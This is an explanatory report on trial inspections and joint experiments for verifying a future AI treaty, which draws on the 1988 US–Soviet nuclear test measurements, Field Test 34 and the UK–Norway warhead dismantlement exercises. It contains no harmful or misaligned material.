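# Trial inspections and joint experiments for testing AI verification before a treaty

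## What a verification trial tests, and what an AI agreement would need checked

A verification trial tests a way of checking compliance before an agreement depends on it. Arms control has long used such trials. In 1988, for instance, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, two years before the treaties that needed such measurements came into force. Researchers and companies now propose similar trials for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), and some have begun to build them.

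In a fairly simple AI agreement, two rival states might each name a set of data centers and promise that those sites will run existing AI models and not train new ones. An inspector inside one of them would see racks of machines that look the same whether they are running models or training them.

### Training, inference and the size of a training run

A data center is a building full of networked computers. The computers that matter here hold AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure its errors and adjust the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model further, usually with far less computing. Inference is the use of the model, for example to answer a customer's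 question, and does not change the weights.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 overview published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues name three inputs to any AI system: data, algorithms and computing hardware, or "compute". They regard compute as the easiest to control because chips are physical objects that have to be kept somewhere, while anyone can copy data and code. They also treat fine-tuning as a separate stage that states must decide whether to govern, so the two states in the example would need more precise wording than "no training".

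Engineers measure a training run's computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rough illustration, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. An agreement can set a compute threshold in FLOP, above which a violation becomes possible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that every collection of chips able to pass the threshold must then be monitored. The states in the example have named sites instead, so they have promised nothing about chips elsewhere.

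Training sends far more data between machines than inference does, and an outsider can measure this difference without reading anything secret. A large training run spreads many copies of the model over many machines. Each copy works on its own share of the data, and at every step the copies exchange gradients, the corrections that each has computed for the weights. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients comes to 1.34 trillion bytes, which a machine must both send and receive. With a step every ten seconds or so, that is on the order of 10^11 bytes a second. A group of 72 chips doing inference with the same model, at 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per chip per second and two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 million bytes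 a second. The gap is roughly five orders of magnitude, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured one of similar size between two small test machines. However, the gap depends on how people train models today, and methods that exchange gradients less often would narrow it.

### What the verifier needs and what the prover withholds

Writers on the subject borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Each state in the example is both. The verifier checks a claim, which is a specific statement that evidence can support or undermine. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, gives sample claims. One is almost exactly the promise in the example, that certain compute does only inference. Another is that the model running on it is a particular one that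 has passed agreed tests. Amodo wrote the paper after senior figures at AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support verification work. The firm builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the verifier's task into four parts. The verifier has to establish that the declared work really produced the models and outputs on record, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, which here means that each model is one of the permitted ones. It also has to establish that declared work accounts for all the chip time at known sites, and that there are no hidden sites. A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever part gives the lowest chance of detection, so the whole check is about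 as good as its weakest part. A trial inside a declared data center can test at most the first three parts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as violations come to need less compute, because a small facility looks much like any other building.

The promise in the example is also a negative one. A state can prove that it has trained a model by showing it, but to prove that it has trained none, it must account for what all its chips were doing. Harack and colleagues think finite compute helps somewhat, because if the verifier has confirmed that 95% of a site's chip-hours went to inference, at most 5% remain for anything else. Whether that is good enough depends on the site. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5% equals 5,000 chips running full time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives 5,000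 chips as an example of a modest holding that could be combined with others to carry out a large training run.

A complete record of what every chip did would show whether a host had complied with an agreement, but no host would hand it over, because it would contain customers' data, the methods that give a company its lead, and the model weights, which a thief could copy and run. Armed forces may refuse even to disclose where their chips are. The verifier also has reasons to keep its tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a prover who has seen the tests can prepare a model to pass them.

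Nuclear arms control offers two ways around this conflict. Managed access means negotiated procedures that let inspectors check a claim while the host protects unrelated secrets. An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, such as yes or no. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes both in use at a mock weapons laboratory. Hosts escorted the inspectors, shrouded sensitive objects and read the inspectors' notes. A detector showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared radioactive material and a red light if it did not. The two countries designed the detector together because the light was all that anyone saw, and the inspectors would otherwise have had little reason to trust a green one.

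For AI, the information barrier would be a computer. In the main scheme in the Oxford overview, equipment in the prover's data center issues cryptographic commitments, short strings that each identify a file without revealing its contents. The prover later sends the actual files to a neutral data center that both sides built and guard together. Programs there confirm that the files match the commitments, apply the agreed rules and release only the verdict.

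### The methods on offer

Inspection is the oldest method. People visit a site, count chips and set up cameras, and in a challenge inspection they come at short notice because the other side suspects a violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now, though laborious and unable to give continuous coverage. Security features inside chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software or model the chip is running. Attached monitors sit outside the chip and include network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable, and sensors that record power or current. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, sketches a gateway that would capture everything passing between a cluster and the outside world. Recomputation reruns a sample of the declared work to check whether it gives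 the recorded output. Remote sensing, mostly by satellite, looks for undeclared sites by their buildings, cooling equipment and heat. Whistleblower programs and interviews collect information from people who may know of a violation, and their value depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal those accomplices are. Model tests, or evaluations, measure what a system can do.

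Treaty proposals more often include the verification methods with the most precedent. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and six include satellites. Four include chip features, four include off-chip devices and three include recomputation.

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and judge whether states could verify each one today and after five years of serious effort. States can already verify agreements to pool resources. They can also verify transfers of knowledge or of chips, provided the sending state can tolerate the risk of later misuse. A system for detecting and responding to computational emergencies is rated "no" today and "maybe" in five years. Within regulation, detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons remain very hard to verify, while rules on data center computation,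 the kind in the example, move from "no" to "yes".

That "yes" is a forecast that Harack and colleagues made under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. They think attached hardware might take as little as several months of focused work. New mechanisms inside chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around both the chip features and the attached monitors until research advances a good deal, and they ask for pilot programs and red teaming. Scher and Thiergart also think most technical methods are years away, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. With that access, the example might be checkable much sooner, but foreign inspectors would get far closer to the host's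 secrets.

### Four questions for a trial

A verification trial can test four things: whether an instrument works, whether people can carry out the procedure around it, whether the method holds up against an opponent trying to defeat it, and whether both sides will accept the result. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it is easy to credit a successful trial with more than it showed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates this.

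Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and fitted a program to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. The monitor's detection probability is how often it catches real cheating, and its false-alarm rate is how often it wrongly flags honest behavior. On the test day it caught every scored episode of hidden training and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, though one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. If 10,000 chips each raised false alarms that often, inspectors would have to explain more than a thousand every hour.

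Verification can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, offers "credible" rather than absolute assurance in its safeguards glossary, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter states. The glossary's example of an inspection task has a 50% chance of finding gross defects. Five independent checks at 50% would miss a persistent cheat about 3% of the time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on verification between rival states, says deterrence requires that the probability of detection, multiplied by the cheat's loss if detected, exceed the expected gain.

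Procedure matters because Kimpson's monitor depends on recordings that inspectors make beforehand on the operator's hardware. If they forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise false alarms almost constantly whenever that work runs. A slightly different omission makes it miss all the hidden training, even though the sensor is equally good in both cases. Only a mock inspection, a rehearsed site visit in which people play inspectors and hosts under written rules, can show whether inspectors would get the recordings right while working under escort and to a timetable.

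An opponent can deliberately cause the silent failure by running a little training while the inspectors record. Repeating the check then doesn't help, because every repetition has the same flaw and the checks are no longer independent. A red team looks for such tricks by trying to cheat or attack the system to expose its weaknesses. Kimpson tested five ways of disguising training, but not an operator who adapts to the detector, as a state could by rehearsing in secret on a replica. For similar reasons, Harack doubts that confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data private while a program uses it, would withstand a determined great power.

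An alarm during a real agreement could be caused by cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, and that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off violations as faults. It proposes that the parties learn the typical false alarms through testing, and agree in advance on escalating steps of disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

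Joint measurements like those of 1988 test instruments and, because both sides take part, also provide some evidence about acceptance. Exercises with dummy warheads, practice inspections at chemical plants and military bases, and mock inspections of AI data centers mainly test procedure. Pilots on working AI servers also test instruments, and red teams on the same servers play the opponent. Government institutes that test a company's models before release practice handling access and secrets. Searches for data centers in public information show what remote methods can find, mostly among owners who are not hiding. Simulated disputes over an ambiguous alarm need no instrument and provide evidence about acceptance. Most of these are cooperative trials, in which the host has agreed to take part and has no present reason to cheat, so a success is weaker evidence about a determined opponent than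 about anything else.

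## The 1988 US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 consisted of two underground nuclear explosions, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The governments wanted to settle a long argument about whether anyone could measure nuclear tests well enough to enforce a limit on their size.

### The limit and the accusations

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Neither country ratified the treaties, but both said they were complying.

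Each side planned to check the other mainly with seismometers, which record ground waves from explosions thousands of kilometers away. American officials described their yield estimates as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nixon and Ford administrations considered this accurate enough, because they would notice a long series of tests above the limit, and a single one they missed would bring little military advantage.

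Jimmy Carter set the treaty aside to seek a complete ban on testing. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and Ronald Reagan called for new verification terms based on CORRTEX, an on-site technique.

### How a legal test could look like a violation

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude from the size of the seismic waves recorded at many stations, using a logarithmic scale on which each additional unit means waves ten times as large. They then convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield. American analysts knew the yields of US tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but they knew the yields of hardly any Soviet tests.

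An explosion of a given size produces larger seismic waves in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, explained why in its 1988 report *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits it well. An analyst who ignores this difference will overestimate the size of Soviet tests there.

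Published formulas show how large the error can be. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one for each site, where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Semipalatinsk was the main Soviet test site, and the largest tests there took place in its Shagan River area. A test of exactly 150 kilotons, which the treaty allows, has a log Y of 2.176, so its magnitude at Semipalatinsk is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to a log Y of (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.67, which is about 465 kilotons. The legal test therefore appears to be about three times the limit, and any test at Semipalatinsk above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation. A second pair of formulas, in the National Research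 Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives about 420 kilotons for the same 150-kiloton test.

The US government's constants were classified, so these figures illustrate the problem and do not reproduce the government's estimates. American scientists had seen the effect as early as 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. In 1977 the scientific panel of the Air Force center that monitored Soviet tests agreed that its estimates needed correcting. But the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because, according to van der Vink and Paine, it did not want to risk underestimating a Soviet test. In the worked example, half the correction still leaves a reading of about 265 kilotons. The government raised the correction several times over the next decade, but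 the accusations continued.

Some readings would exceed 150 kilotons even with a perfect correction, because every measurement has random scatter. If a country tests right at the limit, about half of the yield estimates will come out slightly above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates over 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests did when analysts measured them the same way. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

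Averaging more stations and more types of wave reduces scatter but not the bias between sites, which pushes every reading in the same direction. To remove that bias, analysts have to calibrate the site by recording the waves from an explosion there whose yield is already known. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such yields, but only after ratification, and it gave neither side a way to check the numbers it received. The United States declined to ratify because its measurements were poor, so it did not receive the data that would have improved them.

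### How CORRTEX turns a crushed cable into a yield

CORRTEX measures an explosion from about ten meters away. Engineers drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it until the end hangs deeper than the device. When the device explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, which short-circuits at the crushed point. Equipment on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return to measure the length still intact, which shrinks as the shock wave grows. The electromagnetic pulse from the explosion marks the start of the measurement, which takes a few thousandths of a second.

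The intact length gives the depth of the crushed point. Combined with the sideways distance between the two holes, that depth gives the radius of the shock wave by simple geometry. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster, so the radius at a given moment depends on the yield. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the formula that American scientists fitted to their own tests, with the radius R in meters, the yield W in kilotons and the time t in milliseconds:

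R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

Two milliseconds after a 150-kiloton explosion, the shock wave's radius R is 21 meters. If the cable hangs 10 meters to the side, the shock wave has by then crushed it up to a point 18.5 meters above the level of the device. For an explosion of this size, analysts use many such readings, taken between roughly 0.5 and 2.6 milliseconds after detonation, to find the yield that fits them best.

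The method is very sensitive to errors in distance because the inferred yield grows with nearly the sixth power of the radius. If surveyors misjudge the gap between the holes and the radius is calculated as 22 meters instead of 21, the estimated yield rises from 150 kilotons to about 195. The formula also assumes the types of rock that American scientists had tested in. When they applied it to a small explosion in dry, loose sediment, it gave only about 60% of the true yield. A large canister or an odd-shaped chamber around the device can also distort the shock wave. Inspectors therefore need rock samples from the site and some control over how the host sets up its test.

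The Reagan administration estimated that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, based on four experiments in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could reach a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 at Semipalatinsk without calibration and 1.3 with it. Seismometers also cover unannounced tests, whereas CORRTEX works only when the host says where and when it will test and lets foreigners stay at the site for about ten weeks beforehand. The office suggested using CORRTEX on a few explosions to calibrate the seismic method and then relying on seismometers, but the administration wanted CORRTEX as the routine method.

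### The two explosions

Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories began working on verification with diplomats in Geneva in 1987. That December the two governments agreed to run a joint experiment "to facilitate an agreement on effective verification measures", according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Their foreign ministers signed the detailed terms in Moscow the following May. Each country would host one explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons, and each could measure both explosions on site with CORRTEX-type instruments and seismometers. The two sides also exchanged the yields of five past tests at each site.

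The American explosion, named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988. *The Washington Post* reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently from two cables in different holes. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the Americans' preferred method had put their own test over the limit. It said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which was also the planned yield. Van der Vink and Paine note that CORRTEX had still performed within its stated accuracy. That accuracy was a factor of 1.3, so a true yield of 140 kilotons could give readings from about 108 to 182. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the limit, although Soviet tests with similar readings had brought accusations of violations.

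The Soviet explosion followed at Shagan River on September 14. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, cites a *New York Times* report that the Americans measured its yield on site as 115 kilotons and the Soviets as 122. The two figures differ by 6%, and Sykes and a colleague found that both fitted the yield formulas they had built from seismic data elsewhere. The explosion was the only Soviet test whose yield outside experts had ever measured on site, so it gave American seismologists a calibration point that didn't depend on Soviet reports.

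These numbers come from the press because both governments kept the official results secret. According to a sworn deposition, a Soviet deputy foreign minister said his side had proposed publishing the results and the Americans had refused. Outside scientists therefore could not check how well either method performed.

The White House announced in a second statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness". The experiments showed that both countries' instruments worked at Shagan River and that foreign teams could use them at a secret site without ruining the host's test. But two explosions are too few to establish accuracy to within a factor of 1.3 at 95% confidence, and neither host was trying to disguise its yield, as a government testing above the limit might.

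### Did the experiment lead to ratification?

In June 1990 the two countries signed new verification protocols. For tests planned at more than 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield on site and use seismic stations inside the host country. The US Senate approved both treaties unanimously on September 25, and they came into force that December.

Many accounts treat ratification as a result of the experiment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a history with recollections from participants, says the steps developed at the two sites "made possible" ratification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) likewise presents the experiments as how the two countries reached the agreement on verification they needed before ratifying. Some evidence supports this view. The Senate had twice failed to complete ratification,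 and several senators had said they lacked confidence in the measurements. In February 1990, after the experiment and the exchange of past yields, the US government stopped repeating its charge of "likely" violations and wrote only of what "past evidence suggested".

Van der Vink and Paine give a more political explanation. They argue that the seismic methods of the time were already adequate and that the real dispute was inside the US government, over whether to limit testing at all. On their account, the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed any further limits and saw that prompt ratification would turn attention to a complete ban. CORRTEX suited them because it was useless for detecting secret tests, so work on it did nothing to make a complete ban more verifiable. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban inside the government saw the method's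 limitations as virtues. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

Paine and van der Vink had their own interests. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a test ban, and van der Vink worked for a university consortium that was installing seismometers in the Soviet Union. Still, Gaffney had little reason to help their case, and the Office of Technology Assessment had reached similar technical conclusions before either explosion.

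The two explanations can be reconciled. The administration had spent years calling seismic verification inadequate, so it could hardly submit the treaty on that basis. It needed the Soviet Union to accept on-site measurement, and the experiment showed that this was workable. The experiment was therefore probably necessary for ratification on Washington's terms. It is much less likely that a lack of scientific data had held up ratification, since an administration that wanted the treaty could have ratified it in the 1970s and obtained the calibration data then. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on October 24, 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the new rules.

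### The Black Sea experiment

A trial at sea the following year had a different outcome. In the negotiations that produced the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators objected that nobody could verify such a limit, because nuclear and conventional versions look alike. Inspections would also have ended the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a given ship carried nuclear weapons.

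In July 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged for American and Soviet scientists to examine a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. The Americans placed a germanium detector, which sorts gamma rays by their energy, on the closed launch tube and identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Steve Fetter and colleagues, who published the measurements in *Science* in 1990, estimated that the detector could have done this from about 4 meters away, without revealing the details of the warhead's design. A neutron detector on a Soviet helicopter picked up the warhead from several tens of meters away.

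This showed that simple equipment could detect an unshielded warhead at short range on a ship whose owner cooperated. It did not show what a navy could hide with shielding, or how inspectors would get close enough to the ships that mattered. The two governments kept these missiles out of the START treaty and exchanged political declarations about their numbers, with no inspections on board. The US government did not want a limit on the missiles, even though the detectors had worked about as well as anyone could have hoped.

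### What made the experiments possible

The Joint Verification Experiment addressed an unusually narrow question. The existing treaty set a numerical limit and both governments said they were obeying it, so they only had to agree on how to measure one physical quantity, the yield of a nuclear test. Proposals for a US–Chinese equivalent on AI have no agreed limit to start from. A host country could also check other methods against its own measurement, because scientists can determine the yield of their own test to within about 10% from its radioactive debris.

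Both governments also expected to gain. Washington wanted CORRTEX accepted, while Mikhail Gorbachev, in power since 1985, wanted agreements to reduce nuclear and conventional forces. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that by then Moscow mainly wanted "not to offend" the American administration in the testing talks. The Soviet side took a risk in agreeing, because a calibrated site would make it easier to estimate the yields of past and future Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment reports an argument that a government that had been cheating would never have made the offer.

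Most of the technology existed before the diplomats asked for it. American laboratories had used CORRTEX on about 100 of their own tests, though mostly with the cable in the same hole as the device. Its worst security problem was that the cable picks up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed record of that pulse would reveal how the weapon works. The designers had built equipment that avoided recording the sensitive part, and the United States could insist that Soviet instruments in Nevada do the same. American weapons laboratories had judged that they could tolerate the restrictions on their test program for several years.

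The United States and the Soviet Union each hosted one nuclear explosion and inspected the other's. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the personal contact with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures they developed.

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to install three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. American instruments had been running in the area before the two governments began designing their own experiment.

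## Warhead dismantlement exercises, from Field Test 34 to UK–Norway and after

A good seismometer can detect an underground nuclear test, but a warhead awaiting dismantlement sits in a closed container, and its owner wants outsiders to learn as little about it as possible. To verify its destruction, inspectors need to know that the object is a warhead and that nobody diverts the nuclear material while they are elsewhere. They cannot look inside because the design is secret. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others obtain nuclear weapons, so these states may not show a design to inspectors from countries without them.

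### Field Test 34

In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same with 40,000. Both countries would obtain the material by destroying warheads in front of inspectors. The Defense Department and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already had a joint program for testing such ideas, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* dates to 1963. They used it to test this one in 1967.

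From June to October, 26 inspectors, nearly all of them serving American officers, followed 72 objects through four weapons plants. Forty were real bombs and warheads due for retirement, and 32 were fakes. The organizers designed three of the four types of fake so that inspectors would detect each at a successively higher level of access. They expected the fourth, made from a training warhead for an anti-aircraft missile, to pass as real at every level. Inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give a reason to doubt it.

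The results below come from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the final report on the test. Each level includes the rights of the levels above it in the table, and the last column gives the number of secrets exposed over the whole process.

| Level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | All calls correct | Classified items exposed |
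|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 85% | 3% | 48% | 34 |
| 2 | Look through access doors, use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| 3 | Take photographs, use neutron and gamma detectors | 92% | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| 4 | Study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 80% | 112 |

The overall scores overstate how well the inspectors did. Calling every object real would have been right 56% of the time, and at the lowest level the inspectors did worse than that. They caught almost no fakes there and wrongly rejected 15% of the real weapons, which the agency attributed partly to guesswork. Even with X-rays, they missed more than a third of the fakes. These rates also depend on the fakes the organizers built, and a state with years to prepare might build better ones.

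Secrets leaked in ways the plants' managers might not have expected. Inspectors could work out the frequency of one weapon's radar fuse by measuring an antenna on its casing. Tools and shipping containers revealed the dimensions of the parts they were made to hold. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material from a work area, and analyzing it revealed more classified information. The hosts had chosen not to hide anything so that they could count what would leak, and the agency thought a purpose-built plant could protect most of it if inspectors only looked at the weapons from outside. But with close to that level of access, inspectors had caught 3% of the fakes. The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

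The inspectors did worst at the end of the process, when they checked the purity and composition of the recovered uranium and plutonium in the hosts' laboratories. Laboratory staff cheated on 187 of 504 sample operations. One trick was to adjust a measuring instrument remotely so that it overstated the share of uranium-235 by 2%. The inspectors caught seven of the 187, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or a technician made a mistake. Three professional scientists from one of the plants then repeated some of the analyses and caught none.

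The US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted beforehand that the test was worth running. Its staff memo, *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), noted that officials had decided it would not matter whether the weapons were real, provided the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium reached peaceful uses. This is a reasonable way to avoid the hardest question, but it makes verification depend on the laboratory analysis, which the test showed a host could defeat. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory.

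### Why Britain and Norway worked together

Field Test 34 was an American exercise with American inspectors, and its report was secret. *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development* (von Hippel, 1990) summarized the report after the agency released most of the text in response to a freedom-of-information request. By then nobody had tried a similar inspection with a country that had no nuclear weapons, although the NPT commits all its members to pursue disarmament under international control.

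At the treaty's 2005 review conference, nuclear and non-nuclear states failed to agree on a final document. Britain had spent several years studying how to verify dismantlement and offered to work with others. Norwegian experts reviewed the British research and warned that non-nuclear states might distrust a verification system designed without them, even if it worked. In 2007 four Norwegian laboratories began a joint program with the British defense ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads.

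VERTIC, a London research group on verification, was the independent observer and sat in on the planning from the start. Its report, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), says that Britain mainly wanted non-nuclear states to understand how complicated the task was, and saw workable procedures as a bonus. The report is franker about mistakes than the official one. A private foundation paid for it, though both governments were among VERTIC's funders.

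### Torland, Luvania and the Odin bomb

The planners invented two countries, Torland and Luvania. Torland had nuclear weapons and had promised to dismantle its ten remaining Odin bombs. Luvania had no nuclear weapons and would send inspectors to watch the dismantlement of one of the bombs. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania. This reversed their real roles, so the hosts had no real weapons secrets to give away, and each side had to argue the other's case. A Norwegian nuclear site served as Torland's weapons laboratory. The bomb was a mock-up that Hoibraten (2011) describes as a pretended 30-kiloton plutonium weapon. In place of plutonium it contained cobalt-60, a radioactive surrogate, or stand-in, that can't be used to make a nuclear bomb.

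The inspectors first came in December 2008 to see the buildings and negotiate what they could do there. They asked to measure the bomb outside its container, to be sure the reading didn't come from something packed beside it. Torland refused, suspecting a trick. The British players later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the weapon's shape. Torland also preferred to agree to things "in principle", which left it room to object later. The players realized that a cynical host could use safety rules to keep inspectors out of awkward places.

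### A day of inspection

The dismantlement took place over several days in June 2009. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2010) describes the daily routine in detail.

In the morning the two teams met at the inspector station and went through the day's operations. The station was a room in a low-security part of the site where the inspectors could use their own computers. The host supplied seals, which the inspectors coated with glitter mixed into an adhesive. The grains settle at random, so swapping a seal for a copy would change the pattern.

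At the entrance to the high-security area, guards checked each inspector's identity against a résumé sent in advance. The inspectors handed over phones and watches, went through a metal-detector search and pretended to change into clothes provided by the host. They received numbered notepads and pens.

Before the weapon arrived, the inspectors swept the empty dismantlement area with handheld gamma-ray and neutron monitors, because a hidden source is harder to shield against both than against one. They fixed seals inside the area and photographed the glitter in them. Simulated cameras watched the ceilings and the exits that nobody was due to use. An information barrier, a detector with a red and a green light, then confirmed that the closed container held the declared material.

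The inspectors now had to leave, because watching the hosts take the weapon apart would have revealed its design. They stood guard at the entrance and swept every person, tool and container that crossed it, except sealed containers that the hosts had declared to hold the weapon or its parts. When the work stopped, they used the information barrier on the container that was supposed to hold the pit, the plutonium core. They checked all the other containers with ordinary detectors, which should have found nothing, and swept the area again. Then they sealed the pit's container and secured the store where it would be kept overnight.

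As the inspectors left, the hosts collected their notepads and checked them for secrets. Back at their station, the inspectors switched rapidly between old and new photographs of each seal on a screen, so that any change in the glitter would stand out. All this was meant to keep a chain of custody, an unbroken record that the object at the end was the same one that had come in.

### What went wrong

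Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Cloths that hid the host's tools from view could also have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out. An unbriefed staff member pulled on a sealed door and disturbed the seals. According to Cliff and colleagues, camera footage cleared the matter up, but both the cameras and the footage were imaginary.

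The hosts also had trouble. The two sides had agreed that Torland's staff would take every measurement while the inspectors watched. Because of a misunderstanding, the inspectors took all the measurements, and there were so few escorts that the inspectors were sometimes unsupervised. In a real weapons plant, this could have been a serious breach. The written agreement also had gaps. The planners filled them between the two visits with invented minutes, but many of the British players had not read them.

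The inspectors nonetheless reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. They were more cautious about saying the object had been an Odin bomb, because none of their measurements could prove it. Cliff and colleagues think even the inspectors' confidence about the process came partly from how open and friendly the hosts were. Nobody in the exercise tried to cheat, so it provided no estimate of how likely inspectors were to detect cheating. Field Test 34 did measure how often its inspectors were fooled, though they had cruder instruments.

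### The 2010 exercise

In December 2010 Britain and Norway held another exercise, this time with Britain playing the host country, Torland. The planners made the hosts less helpful than before by telling them to put security first and to volunteer nothing. Norwegian inspectors, some with experience of chemical weapons inspections, visited a low-security building at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site that its staff had fitted out to resemble part of a weapons plant. The teams were practicing managed access, which is now also used in plans for inspecting AI data centers.

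The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* (2012) records that Torland refused to release maps of the site or to say how the weapon container was built. It also banned satellite positioning devices and kept its transport timetable secret. It let in four inspectors at a time for 75 minutes, citing rules on explosives and radiation. It also wanted small groups because they are easier to watch. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied to the room with the container, but the hosts had meant the whole building, so the inspectors spent much of the time changing into protective clothing.

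The Norwegians saw the container and completed their formal tasks, but they could not work out which routes someone might use to remove material, and they left with little confidence in the results. The host's attitude probably contributed a good deal to the difference between 2009 and 2010, but the teams, the site and the task had also changed, and the 2010 visit was only a first look at one building.

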